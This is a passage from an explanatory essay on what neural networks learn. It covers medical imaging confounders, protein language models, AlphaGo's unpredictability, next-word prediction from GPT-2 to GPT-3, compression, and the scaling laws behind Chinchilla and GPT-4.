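To find out what the networks used, Poplin and colleagues trained smaller ones that highlighted the parts of each image that mattered most to their predictions. For sex, these were mainly around the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye, and for blood pressure they were often the blood vessels. The highlighted areas show roughly where a network finds its information, but not what that information is. They also came from the smaller networks, which were not the ones that made the best predictions.

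A later analysis of more than 3,000 models, described in Applied Radiology's *Study Evaluates Issues to Consider When Implementing Medical Imaging AI*, confirmed that AI can predict sex from eye images. Predictions of heart risk are less impressive. *Prediction of Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Images using CNNs* (2024) cites a model that predicted high blood pressure from images of the retinal vessels with an AUC of 0.65. Poplin and colleagues' model for heart attacks and similar events reached 0.70, about the same as a standard risk calculator, in a test group where only 150 people had such an event.

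### Race from X-rays

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict whether patients had described themselves as Asian, Black or White, using three collections of chest X-rays from more than 200,000 patients in all. Each network had an AUC between 0.91 and 0.98 on the two collections it had not been trained on. Radiologists generally believe they cannot tell a patient's race from an X-ray. Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, said in MIT's *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased* that many models have "superhuman demographic prediction capacity".

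Race is a social category, and Gichoya and colleagues stress that genetic variation is greater within races than between them, so it was not obvious what the networks were detecting. Body mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55, and the patients' diagnoses alone with at most 0.61. Age, sex, disease and body build together reached 0.65. Clipping the brightest parts of the images to remove information about bone density made little difference. A network could predict race from most single ninths of an X-ray almost as well as from the whole image. It could even do so from images filtered so heavily that the radiologists on the team could not tell they were X-rays.

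A network trained on data with equal rates of disease across racial groups had an AUC of only 0.75, far below the usual 0.97. This result fits less well with the conclusion that the networks were not relying on differences in disease rates.

Other researchers have since found more of the explanation in how hospitals take the images and whom they treat. *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024) traced part of the effect to the settings used to take and process the X-ray. *RadDiff* (2026) compared X-rays that a network had confidently classified as showing White or Asian patients, and concluded that non-biological differences largely drove the predictions. *Bias in vital signs?* (Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues, 2025) reports that models can learn race or ethnicity from vital signs alone, without any images.

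Duffy, Clarke and colleagues (2022), in *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, used ultrasound videos of the heart to show that a network can appear to recognize race when it is recognizing something else that differs between the groups. At a second hospital, their networks predicted sex well, with an AUC of 0.85, but race less well, with AUCs of 0.63 to 0.71. The researchers then built training sets in which race and sex were linked. At the extreme, every White patient was male and every other patient female. The more closely the two were linked, the better the networks appeared to predict race, until they did about as well as networks trained to predict sex. The link barely affected the prediction of sex.

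A model that can predict race does not necessarily use race to diagnose disease. In *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, Sutariya and Petersen (2026) trained networks only to detect disease, then tested how well race could be predicted from their representations. At another hospital, the AUC was 0.62. Cropping the X-rays to the lungs lowered it to 0.59 and hardly affected diagnosis. Both AUCs are much lower than Gichoya and colleagues' because the networks were not trained to predict race.

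### Accidental cues

*Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* (2018), by John Zech and colleagues, is the best-known warning about such results. They trained networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from different hospital systems. Pneumonia was much more common in one system than in another, and the metal markers used to label left and right often showed where an X-ray came from. Predicting pneumonia from only the hospital system's pneumonia rate gave an AUC of 0.861 on the combined test images.

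A made-up example shows why this works. Two hospitals each have 1,000 patients. Pneumonia affects 300 patients at the first and 10 at the second. A program gives everyone at the first hospital a high score and everyone at the second a low one. Its AUC is 0.78, although it uses no information about any patient's lungs. Within either hospital, its AUC is 0.5 because all the patients have the same score, which can't help a doctor tell which of them have pneumonia.

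Accidental cues affected later models too. *AI pitfalls and what not to do* describes models for COVID-19 that learned to recognize the institution an image came from instead of signs of the disease. *Systematic investigation into generalization of COVID-19 CT deep learning models* (2021) cites a COVID-19 model whose accuracy fell from 87.68% to 56.16% when it was tested on a different collection of scans.

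Testing a network on another hospital's images rules out cues that exist only where the network trained, but not cues that hospitals share. If many hospitals use portable machines for their sickest patients, a network can treat signs of a portable machine as signs of illness and still do well at other hospitals. Testing within a single hospital prevents the network from gaining accuracy by identifying which hospital an image came from, but Zech and colleagues point out that scanners in intensive care and in outpatient clinics can cause the same problem within one hospital.

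Researchers can also remove a suspected cue, such as a marker, and see whether the score falls. If the score doesn't fall, the network did not need that cue, though it may have used another that carries the same information. Balancing the groups for age, disease and sex rules out those explanations, but researchers can balance only the differences that somebody recorded.

By these standards, the retinal result for sex is fairly secure. The test patients came from the same two sources as the training patients, so the network was not tested at a new site. But the AUC was 0.97 within each source, and EyePACS covers more than 300 clinics with several types of camera. A mark that identified a clinic would help predict sex only if men and women tended to go to different clinics. The X-ray result passed a stronger test, at new sites, and it is well established that networks can predict recorded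 race. It is much less certain what they detect, because disease, access to care and other differences between racial groups may be similar at many hospitals.

### Protein structure from bare sequences

A protein is a chain of amino acids, drawn from 20 common types, that folds into a three-dimensional shape. Biologists have read the amino acid sequences of hundreds of millions of proteins but have measured far fewer shapes. In *Biological structure and function emerge from scaling unsupervised learning to 250 million protein sequences* (2021), Rives, Meier and colleagues treated the sequences as text. They hid some of the amino acids in each sequence and trained their ESM models to predict them. Unlike the medical networks, these models were trained without labels.

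This task teaches a network about shape because of how proteins evolve. Suppose two amino acids with opposite charges are far apart on the chain but touch in the folded protein. If a mutation reverses one charge, the protein may work badly until another mutation reverses the other. Over millions of years, the two positions tend to change together. A network can better guess the amino acid at one position if it takes account of the other, so its internal connections come to reflect which parts of the protein touch.

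Lin, Akin and colleagues scaled this up in *Evolutionary-scale prediction of atomic-level protein structure with a language model* (2023, first released in 2022). Guessing blindly among 20 amino acids gives a perplexity of 20. Their smallest model, with 8 million weights, had a perplexity of 10.45, and their largest, with 15 billion, reached 6.37. As prediction improved, the representations contained better information about structure. The researchers then trained another network to turn the representations into shapes, using known structures and structures predicted by DeepMind's AlphaFold2. The combined system, ESMFold, predicted more than 600 million structures.

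No person can read a protein's detailed shape from its sequence in this way, but ESMFold was less accurate than AlphaFold2, which also compares each protein with related sequences. On one standard set of recent proteins, ESMFold scored 0.83 and AlphaFold2 0.88, where 1 is a perfect match. On a harder set, they scored 0.68 and 0.85. Researchers also disagree about what the ESM models learn. Zhang, Wayment-Steele and colleagues argued in 2024 that the models store statistics about which short pieces of sequence go together rather than learning the physics of folding, which would explain why they do worse on proteins with few known relatives.

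ESM3, described by Hayes, Rao and colleagues in 2025, can also design proteins. It produced a fluorescent protein that shared only 58% of its sequence with the closest known one, and a laboratory test confirmed that it glowed. But ESM3 was trained on structures and descriptions of function as well as sequences, so the result does not show what a model can learn from sequences alone.

### Why a stronger player is hard to predict

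Games offer a simple argument that a system with superhuman skill must sometimes surprise people. If you could predict every chess move AlphaZero would make, you could play as well as it does by making those moves. Since you can't play that well, you can't predict all its moves, though you can still predict that it will beat you. Yudkowsky calls this Vingean uncertainty, after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge.

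Move 37 of AlphaGo's second game against Lee is the usual example. Google puts the chance that a human would have played it at 1 in 10,000, and a Google Arts & Culture exhibition page attributes the estimate to AlphaGo's own calculations. AlphaGo played the move because its search and its evaluation of the resulting positions outweighed what it had learned about how humans play. The move helped it win the game. Lee said he had thought AlphaGo was a machine that calculated probabilities, but that this move convinced him it was creative.

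Most moves that experts almost never play are blunders. Lee also found a good one, move 78 in the fourth game, which had the same estimated probability and led to AlphaGo's only defeat. AlphaGo stands out because it won the match and the programs after it kept winning.

The argument applies only to people working in their heads, since anyone with a copy of the program can find its next move by running it. It holds even if people can predict many individual moves, such as an obvious recapture, as long as they miss enough of the important ones. It does not apply to a game as simple as noughts and crosses, because people already play it perfectly. It explains why people cannot foresee *how* a more skilful system will succeed, but it does not explain DeepMind's surprise at the 4–1 score, which was about how strong AlphaGo was.

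### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

People may be able to learn from a move they could not have predicted. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tested this in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), using a version of AlphaZero trained on chess. They looked for concepts in the network's internal numbers, treating each concept as a direction, *v*, in the space of those numbers. Chess positions that show the concept more strongly lie further along that direction.

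To find one, they took a position in which AlphaZero's search clearly preferred one line of play to another. Let z⁺ be the network's representation of a position on the better line and z⁻ its representation of the matching position on the worse line. They searched for the simplest *v*, meaning the one with the smallest total of absolute values, that satisfied

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step compared. The dot stands for multiplying the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding up the results.

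Many directions found this way might be useless or already familiar to people. The researchers therefore kept only those they could teach to a weaker version of AlphaZero, which they trained on example positions and then tested to check that it chose better moves in new ones. They also compared representations of AlphaZero's games with those of human games, and discarded directions that the human games captured just as well.

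Four leading grandmasters then each tried to solve chess positions that illustrated some of the concepts, studied AlphaZero's choices in such positions, and tried new positions based on the same concepts. They received examples rather than explanations, so they had to work out for themselves what the positions had in common. All four matched AlphaZero's choices more often at the end than at the beginning, though some improved much more than others. Because the study had only four players and no comparison group, it does not show how much of the improvement came from the concepts and how much from practice on unusual positions.

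## Learning from raw text by predicting the next word, 2017 to 2023

The protein models learned about shape because shape helps to predict amino acids. Language models likewise learn about the world because this helps them predict the next word, but text covers many more subjects than protein sequences do. Between 2017 and 2020, OpenAI trained a series of language models that learned to do things nobody had specifically trained them to do.

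### What the next word can depend on

Predicting the next word sounds like a narrow skill, but the right word can depend on almost anything. A different kind of knowledge helps with the last word of each of these passages:

| Passage | What helps to predict the last word |
|---|---|
| The keys to the old cabinet *were* | The subject, "keys", is plural, although the nearest noun is singular |
| The river that runs through Vienna is the *Danube* | A fact about geography |
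| She bought three boxes of 12 eggs and broke five eggs, so the number left was *31* | A multiplication and a subtraction |
| Maya was secretly planning Leo's party for Saturday. When he asked about her plans for that day, she said she had *none* | Leo does not know about the party, and Maya wants to keep it that way |
| Suppose √2 = a/b, where a and b are whole numbers with no common factor. Then a² = 2b², so a is even. If a = 2c, then b² = 2c², so b is *even* | The argument that worked for a also works for b |

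A network that has learned only that the passage about eggs ends in a number might spread its probability evenly over the numbers from 1 to 50. Its loss on "31" would be ln 50, or 3.9 nats. A network that does the sum and gives 31 a probability of 0.9 would have a loss of 0.1 nats. Training therefore favours weight changes that help the network do sums, just as it favours those that help it predict verbs.

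Wei, in *Intuitions on language models*, calls next-word prediction "massively multi-task learning" and estimates that it includes millions of tasks. Most are less clearly defined than the ones above. In Wei's example, a model is given a biography that says Joe Biden married Neilia Hunter, and it must predict the comma that comes next, then the words "a student".

No single passage forces a network to learn the skill. The proof about √2 appears on many web pages, so a network could predict "even" from memory, or copy the word from earlier in the proof. But these shortcuts work badly when the details vary. There are too many possible sums about eggs to memorize, so at some point a network can reduce its loss on them further only by calculating.

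### The sentiment neuron

In 2017 it was unclear whether a task as low-level as predicting the next piece of text could teach a network high-level concepts. Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, tested this by training a network to predict text one byte at a time, which in English usually means one character. They wanted the network to learn a representation of whether a review was positive or negative. Earlier networks trained on unlabelled text had done poorly at this, and the researchers suspected that those networks were too small and had been trained on the wrong kinds of text, such as novels. They therefore used a network with 4,096 units and trained it on 82 million Amazon reviews, which took a month on four graphics cards.

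They then used labelled reviews to train a simple classifier on the values of those units, with a penalty that favoured using only a few. Nearly all of the classifier's accuracy came from one unit, which alone classified 92.30% of a set of film reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for all 4,096 units together. On another set, the classifier needed only 11 labelled examples to match an earlier system that had used 6,920.

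In *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), OpenAI researchers wrote that they were "very surprised" that their network had discovered sentiment by predicting characters, and that it had learned a feature people could interpret. The discovery of sentiment makes sense in hindsight, because a network that keeps track of a reviewer's mood can predict the text better. Someone who begins a review with "I sent this back after two days" will probably go on complaining, which makes some words more likely and others less likely.

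The evidence for the sentiment unit is stronger than for the cat detector. Le and colleagues showed that a unit responded to cats, but Radford and colleagues showed that their unit both responded to sentiment and affected what the network wrote. When they fixed the unit's value at its positive extreme while the network was writing, the network produced praise ("Best hammock ever!"). At the negative extreme it produced complaints, though with some positive sentences among them.

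The network performed worse on text unlike its training data. On Yelp's reviews of businesses, extra labelled examples hardly helped after the first ten or so. Even with the full dataset of 598,000 reviews, its accuracy was 95.22%, slightly below that of a simple classifier that used common short phrases. Radford and colleagues point out that hospitality and location matter in restaurant reviews but rarely come up in product reviews.

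### GPT-2

Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) then trained on broader text. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, they trained GPT-2, a transformer with 1.5 billion weights, on about 8 million web pages that users of the discussion site Reddit had linked to and approved of.

"Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners" (2019) argued that ordinary text already contains examples of many tasks. One page in the training data, for example, quoted a French phrase stamped on patented goods and then gave its English translation. A translation program trained on such pairs is scored only on the translation, while a language model is scored on its prediction of every word on the page, including the translation. A model that could predict such pages perfectly could also translate perfectly.

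It was unclear whether real training would come close to this. Radford and colleagues' "speculation" was that a large enough model would begin to learn such tasks because learning them would help it predict text. To test this, they gave GPT-2 tasks without training it further. For a summary, they added "TL;DR:" ("too long; didn't read") to the end of a news article, since people online often write this before a summary.

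GPT-2 set records on seven of eight tests of language modelling, but it scored 55 out of 100 on questions about a passage, compared with 89 for people. Its summaries were barely better than three sentences picked at random from the article. Their score fell by 6.4 points when the hint "TL;DR:" was removed from the end of the article, so the hint did help. The largest version of GPT-2 answered only 4.1% of a set of factual questions correctly, and the smallest answered no more than 1%.

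GPT-2's ability to translate surprised its researchers because they had deliberately removed pages in other languages from its training data. Only about 10 megabytes of French remained, roughly 500 times less than was normally used to train translation systems without paired translations. GPT-2 still scored 11.5 for French to English on a standard measure of overlap with human translations, compared with 33.5 for the best system trained without paired translations. From English to French it scored 5, slightly worse than replacing each word separately.

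GPT-2 translated poorly, but it had learned something about translation from a tiny amount of data included in its training text by accident. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) predicted that more data and computing power would improve performance on such tasks. It also listed the model's failures, including stories in which fires burned under water.

### GPT-3 and learning from the prompt

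Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, tested that prediction with GPT-3, which had more than a hundred times as many weights as GPT-2. They were particularly interested in what they called in-context learning, in which a model works out a task from its input. Suppose the input is:

pan → nap, tar → rat, pin →

A model that has worked out the pattern will continue with "nip". The weights do not change while it reads, so the two examples affect only its representations of this text. Training on ordinary prediction can teach a model to do this because many documents, such as glossaries and quizzes, repeat a pattern. A network that picks up the pattern from the first few entries has a lower loss on the rest.

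Brown and colleagues compared three ways of presenting a task. In the zero-shot setting, the model receives only an instruction. In the one-shot setting, it also receives one worked example, and in the few-shot setting it receives as many as fit in its input, usually between 10 and 100. On a set of trivia questions, GPT-3 got 64.3% right from the instruction alone. One worked example raised its score to 68.0%, and a longer list of examples raised it to 71.2%. That last score was the highest yet for a model that answered without looking anything up, including models trained specifically for the task.

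OpenAI's researchers partly expected this. Loss had fallen smoothly as models grew, and they thought in-context learning might improve in the same way. It did, and larger models often benefited more from being given examples. But the researchers had forecast only the general trend, not which tasks GPT-3 would be good at. GPT-3 still struggled with some reading comprehension tests and with judging whether one statement followed from another.

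Outsiders were more surprised. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) reports that participants in a workshop on GPT-3 found it remarkable that such abilities came merely from a bigger model and more data.

It was also unclear how much the model was learning from its input. The internet contains plenty of word games, so a model that reverses "pin" might be recognizing a game from its training instead of learning a new one. Brown and colleagues chose their terms to allow for both possibilities. GPT-3 could also use an invented word in a sentence when given one definition. It could not have learned that word in training, but it had probably seen many other definitions followed by examples.

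### Prediction as compression

Better predictors make better compressors, so another way to measure what a model has learned is to use it to compress files. A good compressor gives shorter codes to more likely symbols. If a model gives a symbol a probability of *p*, the ideal length of its code is −log₂ *p* bits. A symbol with a probability of 1/2 takes one bit, and one with a probability of 1/1,024 takes ten.

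A method called arithmetic coding comes very close to these lengths. Suppose an alphabet has only three letters, and a model gives A a probability of 1/2 and B and C 1/4 each. The coder divides the range from 0 to 1 in the same proportions, so A gets 0 to 0.5, B gets 0.5 to 0.75 and C gets 0.75 to 1. To encode "BA", it takes B's range and divides it according to the model's probabilities for the second letter. If those are the same as before, A gets the first half, from 0.5 to 0.625. Every binary fraction that begins 0.100 lies in this range, so the code for "BA" is the three bits 100, two for B and one for A. A decoder with the same model recovers the letters by checking which ranges the code falls into.

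If the model had learned that A nearly always follows B and gave A a probability of 0.99, encoding the A would take only 0.014 bits.

In *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023), Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues tested this with Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion weights. It compressed a billion bytes of Wikipedia to 8.3% of their original size, compared with 32.3% for the common program gzip. Although Chinchilla was trained on text, it also compressed small patches of photographs and short pieces of recorded speech more than PNG and FLAC, formats designed for images and sound. The paper's abstract reports that Chinchilla reduced the images to 43.4% of their size and the speech to 16.4%, while its results table gives 48.0% and 21.0%. PNG reduced the images to 58.5%, and FLAC reduced the speech to 30.3%.

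Chinchilla's weights stayed fixed during the test, and it received each patch or recording in pieces of 2,048 bytes. It had to pick up the patterns in each piece as it went, which is a form of in-context learning. Small transformers trained only on Wikipedia couldn't do this. One compressed Wikipedia to 17.0% of its original size but made the images more than twice as large.

Chinchilla is still impractical as a compressor, because anyone who wants to open the file also needs the model. At two bytes per weight, Chinchilla takes up 140 gigabytes, 140 times the size of the data it compressed. Delétang and colleagues include these figures and point out that large models can save space overall only on enormous amounts of data.

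The result for sound also depended on the recordings. Long, Novack and Donahue (2026), in *Benchmarking Language Modeling for Lossless Compression of Full-Fidelity Audio*, note that the earlier work used 8-bit audio, which is much coarser than a CD. On that audio, the text model Llama 2 had also beaten FLAC. At 16 bits, they found that Llama 2 did slightly worse than FLAC on the same collection of speech, and much worse on commercial music. They also trained transformers with only about 90 million weights on audio. These beat FLAC by an average of 18% at 16 bits but fell 9% short of it at 24 bits. Training on text can help a model with other kinds of data, but in this case training on audio helped much more than size.

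### Why models beat people at prediction

Shlegeris and colleagues ran a guessing game which showed that even small language models beat people at predicting the next token. Some people had believed the opposite, and one widely cited claim put human perplexity at about 12, compared with 20.5 for GPT-3 (lower is better). Shlegeris and colleagues traced the human figure to an experiment in which people rated how human various sentences looked. The experimenters had fitted a curve to the ratings of sentences from a few weak models and extended it far beyond the data. The two figures also came from different collections of text.

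The models' advantage was smaller on whole words, so awkward tokens may account for part of it. But keeping only whole words also removed many rare names, which models predict better than people do, so it is unclear how much of the drop was due to tokenization. Memorized passages probably don't explain the models' scores, since the smallest model was right 48.1% of the time on text from its training data and 48.3% on text from outside it.

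The estimate of human perplexity, which came from comparisons between pairs of tokens, is less certain. Suppose only three words could come next, and you think that one of the wrong words is half as likely as the true one and the other a quarter as likely. Your probability for the true word must then be

1 / (1 + 0.5 + 0.25) = 0.57

A small model picked only a few alternatives to the true word, and the formula corrected for how it picked them. Using so few alternatives tends to understate perplexity for both people and models. Other parts of the method made people score worse. They could choose from only 11 probabilities, and some found the scoring confusing. Someone who says 99% too often will also score poorly, even if they understand the text well. Shlegeris and colleagues think this accounts for part of the high human perplexity.

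At the time, people could still write more coherently than some of the models that beat them at predicting the next word. A writer needs only one good way to continue, but a predictor has to judge how likely every possible continuation is. A predictor also benefits from knowing things that have little to do with good writing, such as whether the author prefers "though" to "although".

### Does human ability set a ceiling?

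In 2023 Yudkowsky used this difference to argue that, contrary to a common belief, a model trained to predict human text can become smarter than the people who wrote it. Suppose a web page contains the line "2,021 = 43 × 47". The author could have multiplied the two primes to get 2,021, but a model that reads from left to right has to factor 2,021 to predict the rest of the line. If the primes have hundreds of digits, a computer can multiply them in an instant, but factoring the result is thought to be immensely harder.

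Yudkowsky did not expect language models to factor numbers like that, but the example shows that text can be harder to predict than to write. He also gave more ordinary cases. A scientific paper reports the results of an experiment, which even the researchers may not have been able to predict. A writer can spend days on a passage that the model has to predict with a fixed amount of calculation for each token. People make mistakes without trying, but predicting which mistakes a person will make requires knowing that person very well. Yudkowsky concluded that the training task is harder than being a human, and that a model good at it would probably not think like a human.

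This is a good argument against a ceiling at human level. The loss keeps falling as long as a model's predictions improve, and models had already passed people at predicting the next word. But the argument gives little indication of how close training will come to perfect prediction. GPT-2 and GPT-3 had the same kind of objective, with equally high ceilings, yet GPT-3 was far more capable.

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI from human feedback, agreed that language models are best thought of as predictors and that perfect prediction would take far more than human intelligence. To show that a system trained on a hard task need not be very capable, he described a version of rock-paper-scissors in which you see your opponent's move in advance, but encrypted. To play perfectly, you would have to break the encryption, which in some sense is much harder than proving Fermat's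 Last Theorem. But a program can win a third of its games without having learned anything about breaking the encryption.

Christiano was more interested in where a model's useful thinking comes from. To find out how a news story will turn out, you could ask the model to predict the outcome directly, or you could ask it to predict what a person would write while thinking the question through, and use that person's conclusion. If the second method works better, some of the model's ability comes from copying useful steps in human reasoning. Christiano thought each method would do better in some ways, because models also pick up a lot of knowledge that people lack. For most economically important work, he expected copying human reasoning to be more useful. He also expected AI to transform the world long before it came close to perfect prediction, so which kind of thinking matters more in practice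 has to be determined by experiment, not from the loss function.

Other replies to Yudkowsky pointed out that a network has a fixed number of weights, and that training tends to use them where they reduce the loss most. Lists of factored numbers are so rare that even perfect factoring would hardly change the average loss, and a truly random error can't be predicted with any reasonable amount of resources. Using the weights for common grammar and well-known facts reduces the loss much more.

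### When training misses an easy solution

Training can also miss a solution that would lower the loss and that the network could easily represent. In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) argue that training sometimes fails to teach the right next step at all. They consider this a deeper problem than the familiar one, that small errors build up. If a model gets each token wrong 1% of the time, the chance of at least one error in 200 tokens is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or 87%. But they argue that a model that usually knows the right next step could check its work and go back.

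Their test is a simple puzzle. Several paths lead out from a central point, and the network has to write down the one that reaches a given goal. Suppose there are two paths from point 8:

8 → 4 → 9 → 2

8 → 7 → 1 → 5

The network receives the links in random order, along with the goal, 5. The easiest way to solve the puzzle is to work backwards. The only link into 5 comes from 1, the only link into 1 comes from 7, and 7 comes from the start, 8, so the answer is 8, 7, 1, 5.

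During training, however, the network is always given the correct earlier part of the answer. Given 7, it can find 1 by looking up the link that starts at 7, and then find 5 in the same way, without using the goal. Only the first step, the choice between 4 and 7, requires it to look ahead. Once the network has learned the lookup, its loss on the later steps is close to zero, so they can no longer help it learn to work backwards. The first step is then very hard to learn on its own, because the network gets it right reliably only if it performs the whole backward search correctly.

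Bachmann and Nagarajan trained several networks, including a large version of GPT-2, on 200,000 of these puzzles until the networks fitted the training data. On new puzzles with *d* paths, the networks were right about 1/*d* of the time, the same as choosing a path at random. When the researchers supplied a random first step, the networks nearly always followed that path to its end, whether or not it led to the goal.

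When the researchers instead trained networks to write the path backwards, from the goal to the start, even small ones learned to solve the puzzle. The networks were therefore capable of the search, but training them to write the answer forwards stopped them from learning it. Hiding the earlier part of the answer during training worked on some of the easier puzzles, but in most cases the networks could not even fit the training data.

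Bachmann and Nagarajan point out that a model could beat people at next-token prediction and still plan poorly, since its lead may come from wider knowledge. Their evidence of poor planning comes from an artificial puzzle, so it does not show how often the problem occurs in ordinary text. They suspect that models have similar trouble with stories, because an author may need to decide on a character's past before writing the opening conflict, but they say this is hard to test.

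A model can get around this problem by writing out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before its answer. In the puzzle, it could first trace the path back from the goal and then write it in the right order. Theoretical work that Bachmann and Nagarajan cite suggests that models can learn some otherwise unlearnable tasks if their training text includes such steps. But people often leave these steps out of what they publish. A mathematician usually publishes the finished proof without the failed attempts, so a model that learns only from published proofs gets little practice at searching for a proof.

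## Scaling laws make average error predictable, 2020 to 2023

When OpenAI's researchers trained GPT-3, they expected a larger model to have a lower loss because they had already measured how loss depends on scale. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion weights on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. Three short formulas fitted the results:

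L = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

L = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095

L = (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050

*L* is the cross-entropy loss in nats. *N* is the number of weights, excluding those that store each token's starting list of numbers, and its formula applies when training data is plentiful. *D* is the number of training tokens, and its formula applies to large models with limited data. *C* is the amount of computation, and its formula applies when developers choose the best model size for their budget. One unit of *C* is the computation that a machine running at a million billion calculations per second does in a day. The large constants depend on how the tokenizer splits text and have no deeper meaning.

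These formulas are power laws, so increasing the resource by a given factor always reduces the loss by the same percentage. One unit of computation gives a loss of 2.66 nats, ten units give 2.37 and a hundred give 2.11. Each tenfold increase multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or 0.89, cutting it by about 11%. Halving the loss would take about a million (2²⁰) times as much computation. The loss falls slowly but very regularly, and it hardly depends on the details of the network. For example, changing the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 made little difference.

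The formulas cannot hold forever, because they would eventually bring the loss close to zero. Nobody can be certain how a sentence beginning "My favourite colour is" will end, so even a perfect predictor would have some loss. A more realistic formula includes a floor and applies the power law only to the loss above it. With an exponent of 0.05, ten times the computation would then cut the loss above the floor by 11%, but later work showed that fitting a floor also changes the exponent.

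### Balancing size and data

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted such a formula to more than 400 training runs at DeepMind:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

*E* is the loss that even a perfect model of the text would have. A / N^α is the extra loss from having a limited number of weights, and B / D^β is the extra loss from training on a limited number of tokens. *A*, *B*, *α* and *β* are fitted constants.

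Kaplan and colleagues had advised developers with ten times the computation to make the model about 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much data. Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and data should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. They traced part of the disagreement to the schedule for reducing the step size during training. The earlier experiments had used the same schedule for every length of training, which made shorter runs look worse than they would have with a schedule matched to their length.

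To test their advice, they trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion weights, on 1.4 trillion tokens. DeepMind's earlier Gopher had used about the same amount of computation for 280 billion weights and 300 billion tokens. With the constants that Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Chinchilla Scaling*, the formula becomes

L = 1.817 + 482 / N^0.348 + 2085 / D^0.366

For Gopher, this gives 0.050 nats of extra loss from limited size and 0.132 from limited data. For Chinchilla, it gives 0.081 and 0.075, a total 0.026 nats lower than Gopher's.

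Despite a difference of only 0.026 nats, Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, compared with 60.0% for Gopher. The formula could not have predicted which subjects would improve. Chinchilla did better than Gopher in 51 subjects but worse in four, including college mathematics and formal logic.

Besiroglu and colleagues re-estimated the constants because the published ones were wrong. They recovered 240 data points from the colours in one of the original graphs and found that the published formula did not fit them. The formula also implied about 70 training tokens per weight, although Chinchilla was trained on 20. The Chinchilla team later confirmed that their fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding had made the problem worse. The corrected formula implies about 20 tokens per weight.

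The corrected formula predicts that ten times as much computation, divided in the best way between model size and training data, will cut the reducible part of the loss by 34%. For a model like Chinchilla, that is only about 0.05 nats, or less than 3% of the total loss. The 2020 formula, which assumes the loss can fall to zero, would predict an 11% cut in the total. Both formulas fitted the experiments behind them, so a good fit does not guarantee a good forecast far beyond the data.

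### What OpenAI predicted before GPT-4

Developers usually cannot afford to train their largest model twice, so they want to know beforehand how it will turn out. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes two such forecasts. For the final loss, the company fitted

L = aC^b + c

where *c* is the floor and *b* is negative, to models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation. It made the forecast shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any partial results. The test text was OpenAI's own code, which it had kept out of the training data. According to the report, the forecast was highly accurate.

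The other forecast concerned HumanEval, a set of programming problems. A model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that work, and OpenAI found that

−(average of ln pass rate) = αC^−k

held approximately, with *α* and *k* fitted to models that had used at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computation. A formula like this can turn smooth progress into a large practical change. If *k* were 0.2, a thousand times the computation would raise a pass rate of 1% to 31%.

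OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecast was very accurate for the third-easiest group and almost as accurate for most others, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group. The formula cannot forecast when a new ability will appear, because it uses the logarithm of the pass rate, and zero has no logarithm. The formula that Krajewski and colleagues later fitted to benchmark scores cannot forecast this either.

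GPT-4 reversed a decline in accuracy among earlier models on Hindsight Neglect, a test of whether a model can judge if a bet was wise given its odds, even if it turned out badly. The test came from a competition to find tasks on which larger models do worse, and the earlier models had become less accurate on it as they grew. Extrapolating from their results would have predicted a further decline for GPT-4.

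These forecasts are better evidence than formulas fitted afterwards, because OpenAI recorded them before training ended. But the company did not disclose GPT-4's size or how much computation its training used, so outsiders cannot repeat the calculation.

### Why the average hides the parts

Ganguli and colleagues had described this combination of predictable loss and unpredictable abilities a year before GPT-4, and argued that it affects how companies behave. Scaling laws make investment less risky because a developer can calculate how much a budget will reduce loss. But the developer can learn little from this calculation about what the model will be able to do, including anything harmful.

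Gopher was one of their examples. Every version with fewer than 6 billion weights scored below 30% on MMLU, where guessing gets 25%, and the full model scored 60%. They also tested language models as recommendation systems, a use researchers did not usually study. To their surprise, larger models did better at this, with very little task-specific information. Researchers still dispute how sudden such improvements are, but even a gradual one can be invisible in the loss.

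Suppose an ability matters for one token in 10,000 and saves 3 nats on each of those tokens. That is a big change where it applies, since it could raise the probability of the right token from 4% to 80%. But the average loss falls by only

3 / 10,000 = 0.0003 nats

By the 2020 formula, doubling the computation cuts a loss of 2 nats by about 0.07. More than 200 new abilities of this size could account for that drop, but so could slightly better predictions of every token, with no new ability. A developer who forecasts the loss perfectly still doesn't know which will happen.

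### The quantization model

The arithmetic explains how a smooth average can conceal sudden changes, but not why the average follows a power law. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) offered an explanation based on three assumptions. The first is that knowledge comes in separate pieces, called quanta, which a model either has or lacks. The second is that models learn the most frequently useful pieces first. The third is that these frequencies follow a power law, so a few pieces are useful very often and a huge number only rarely.

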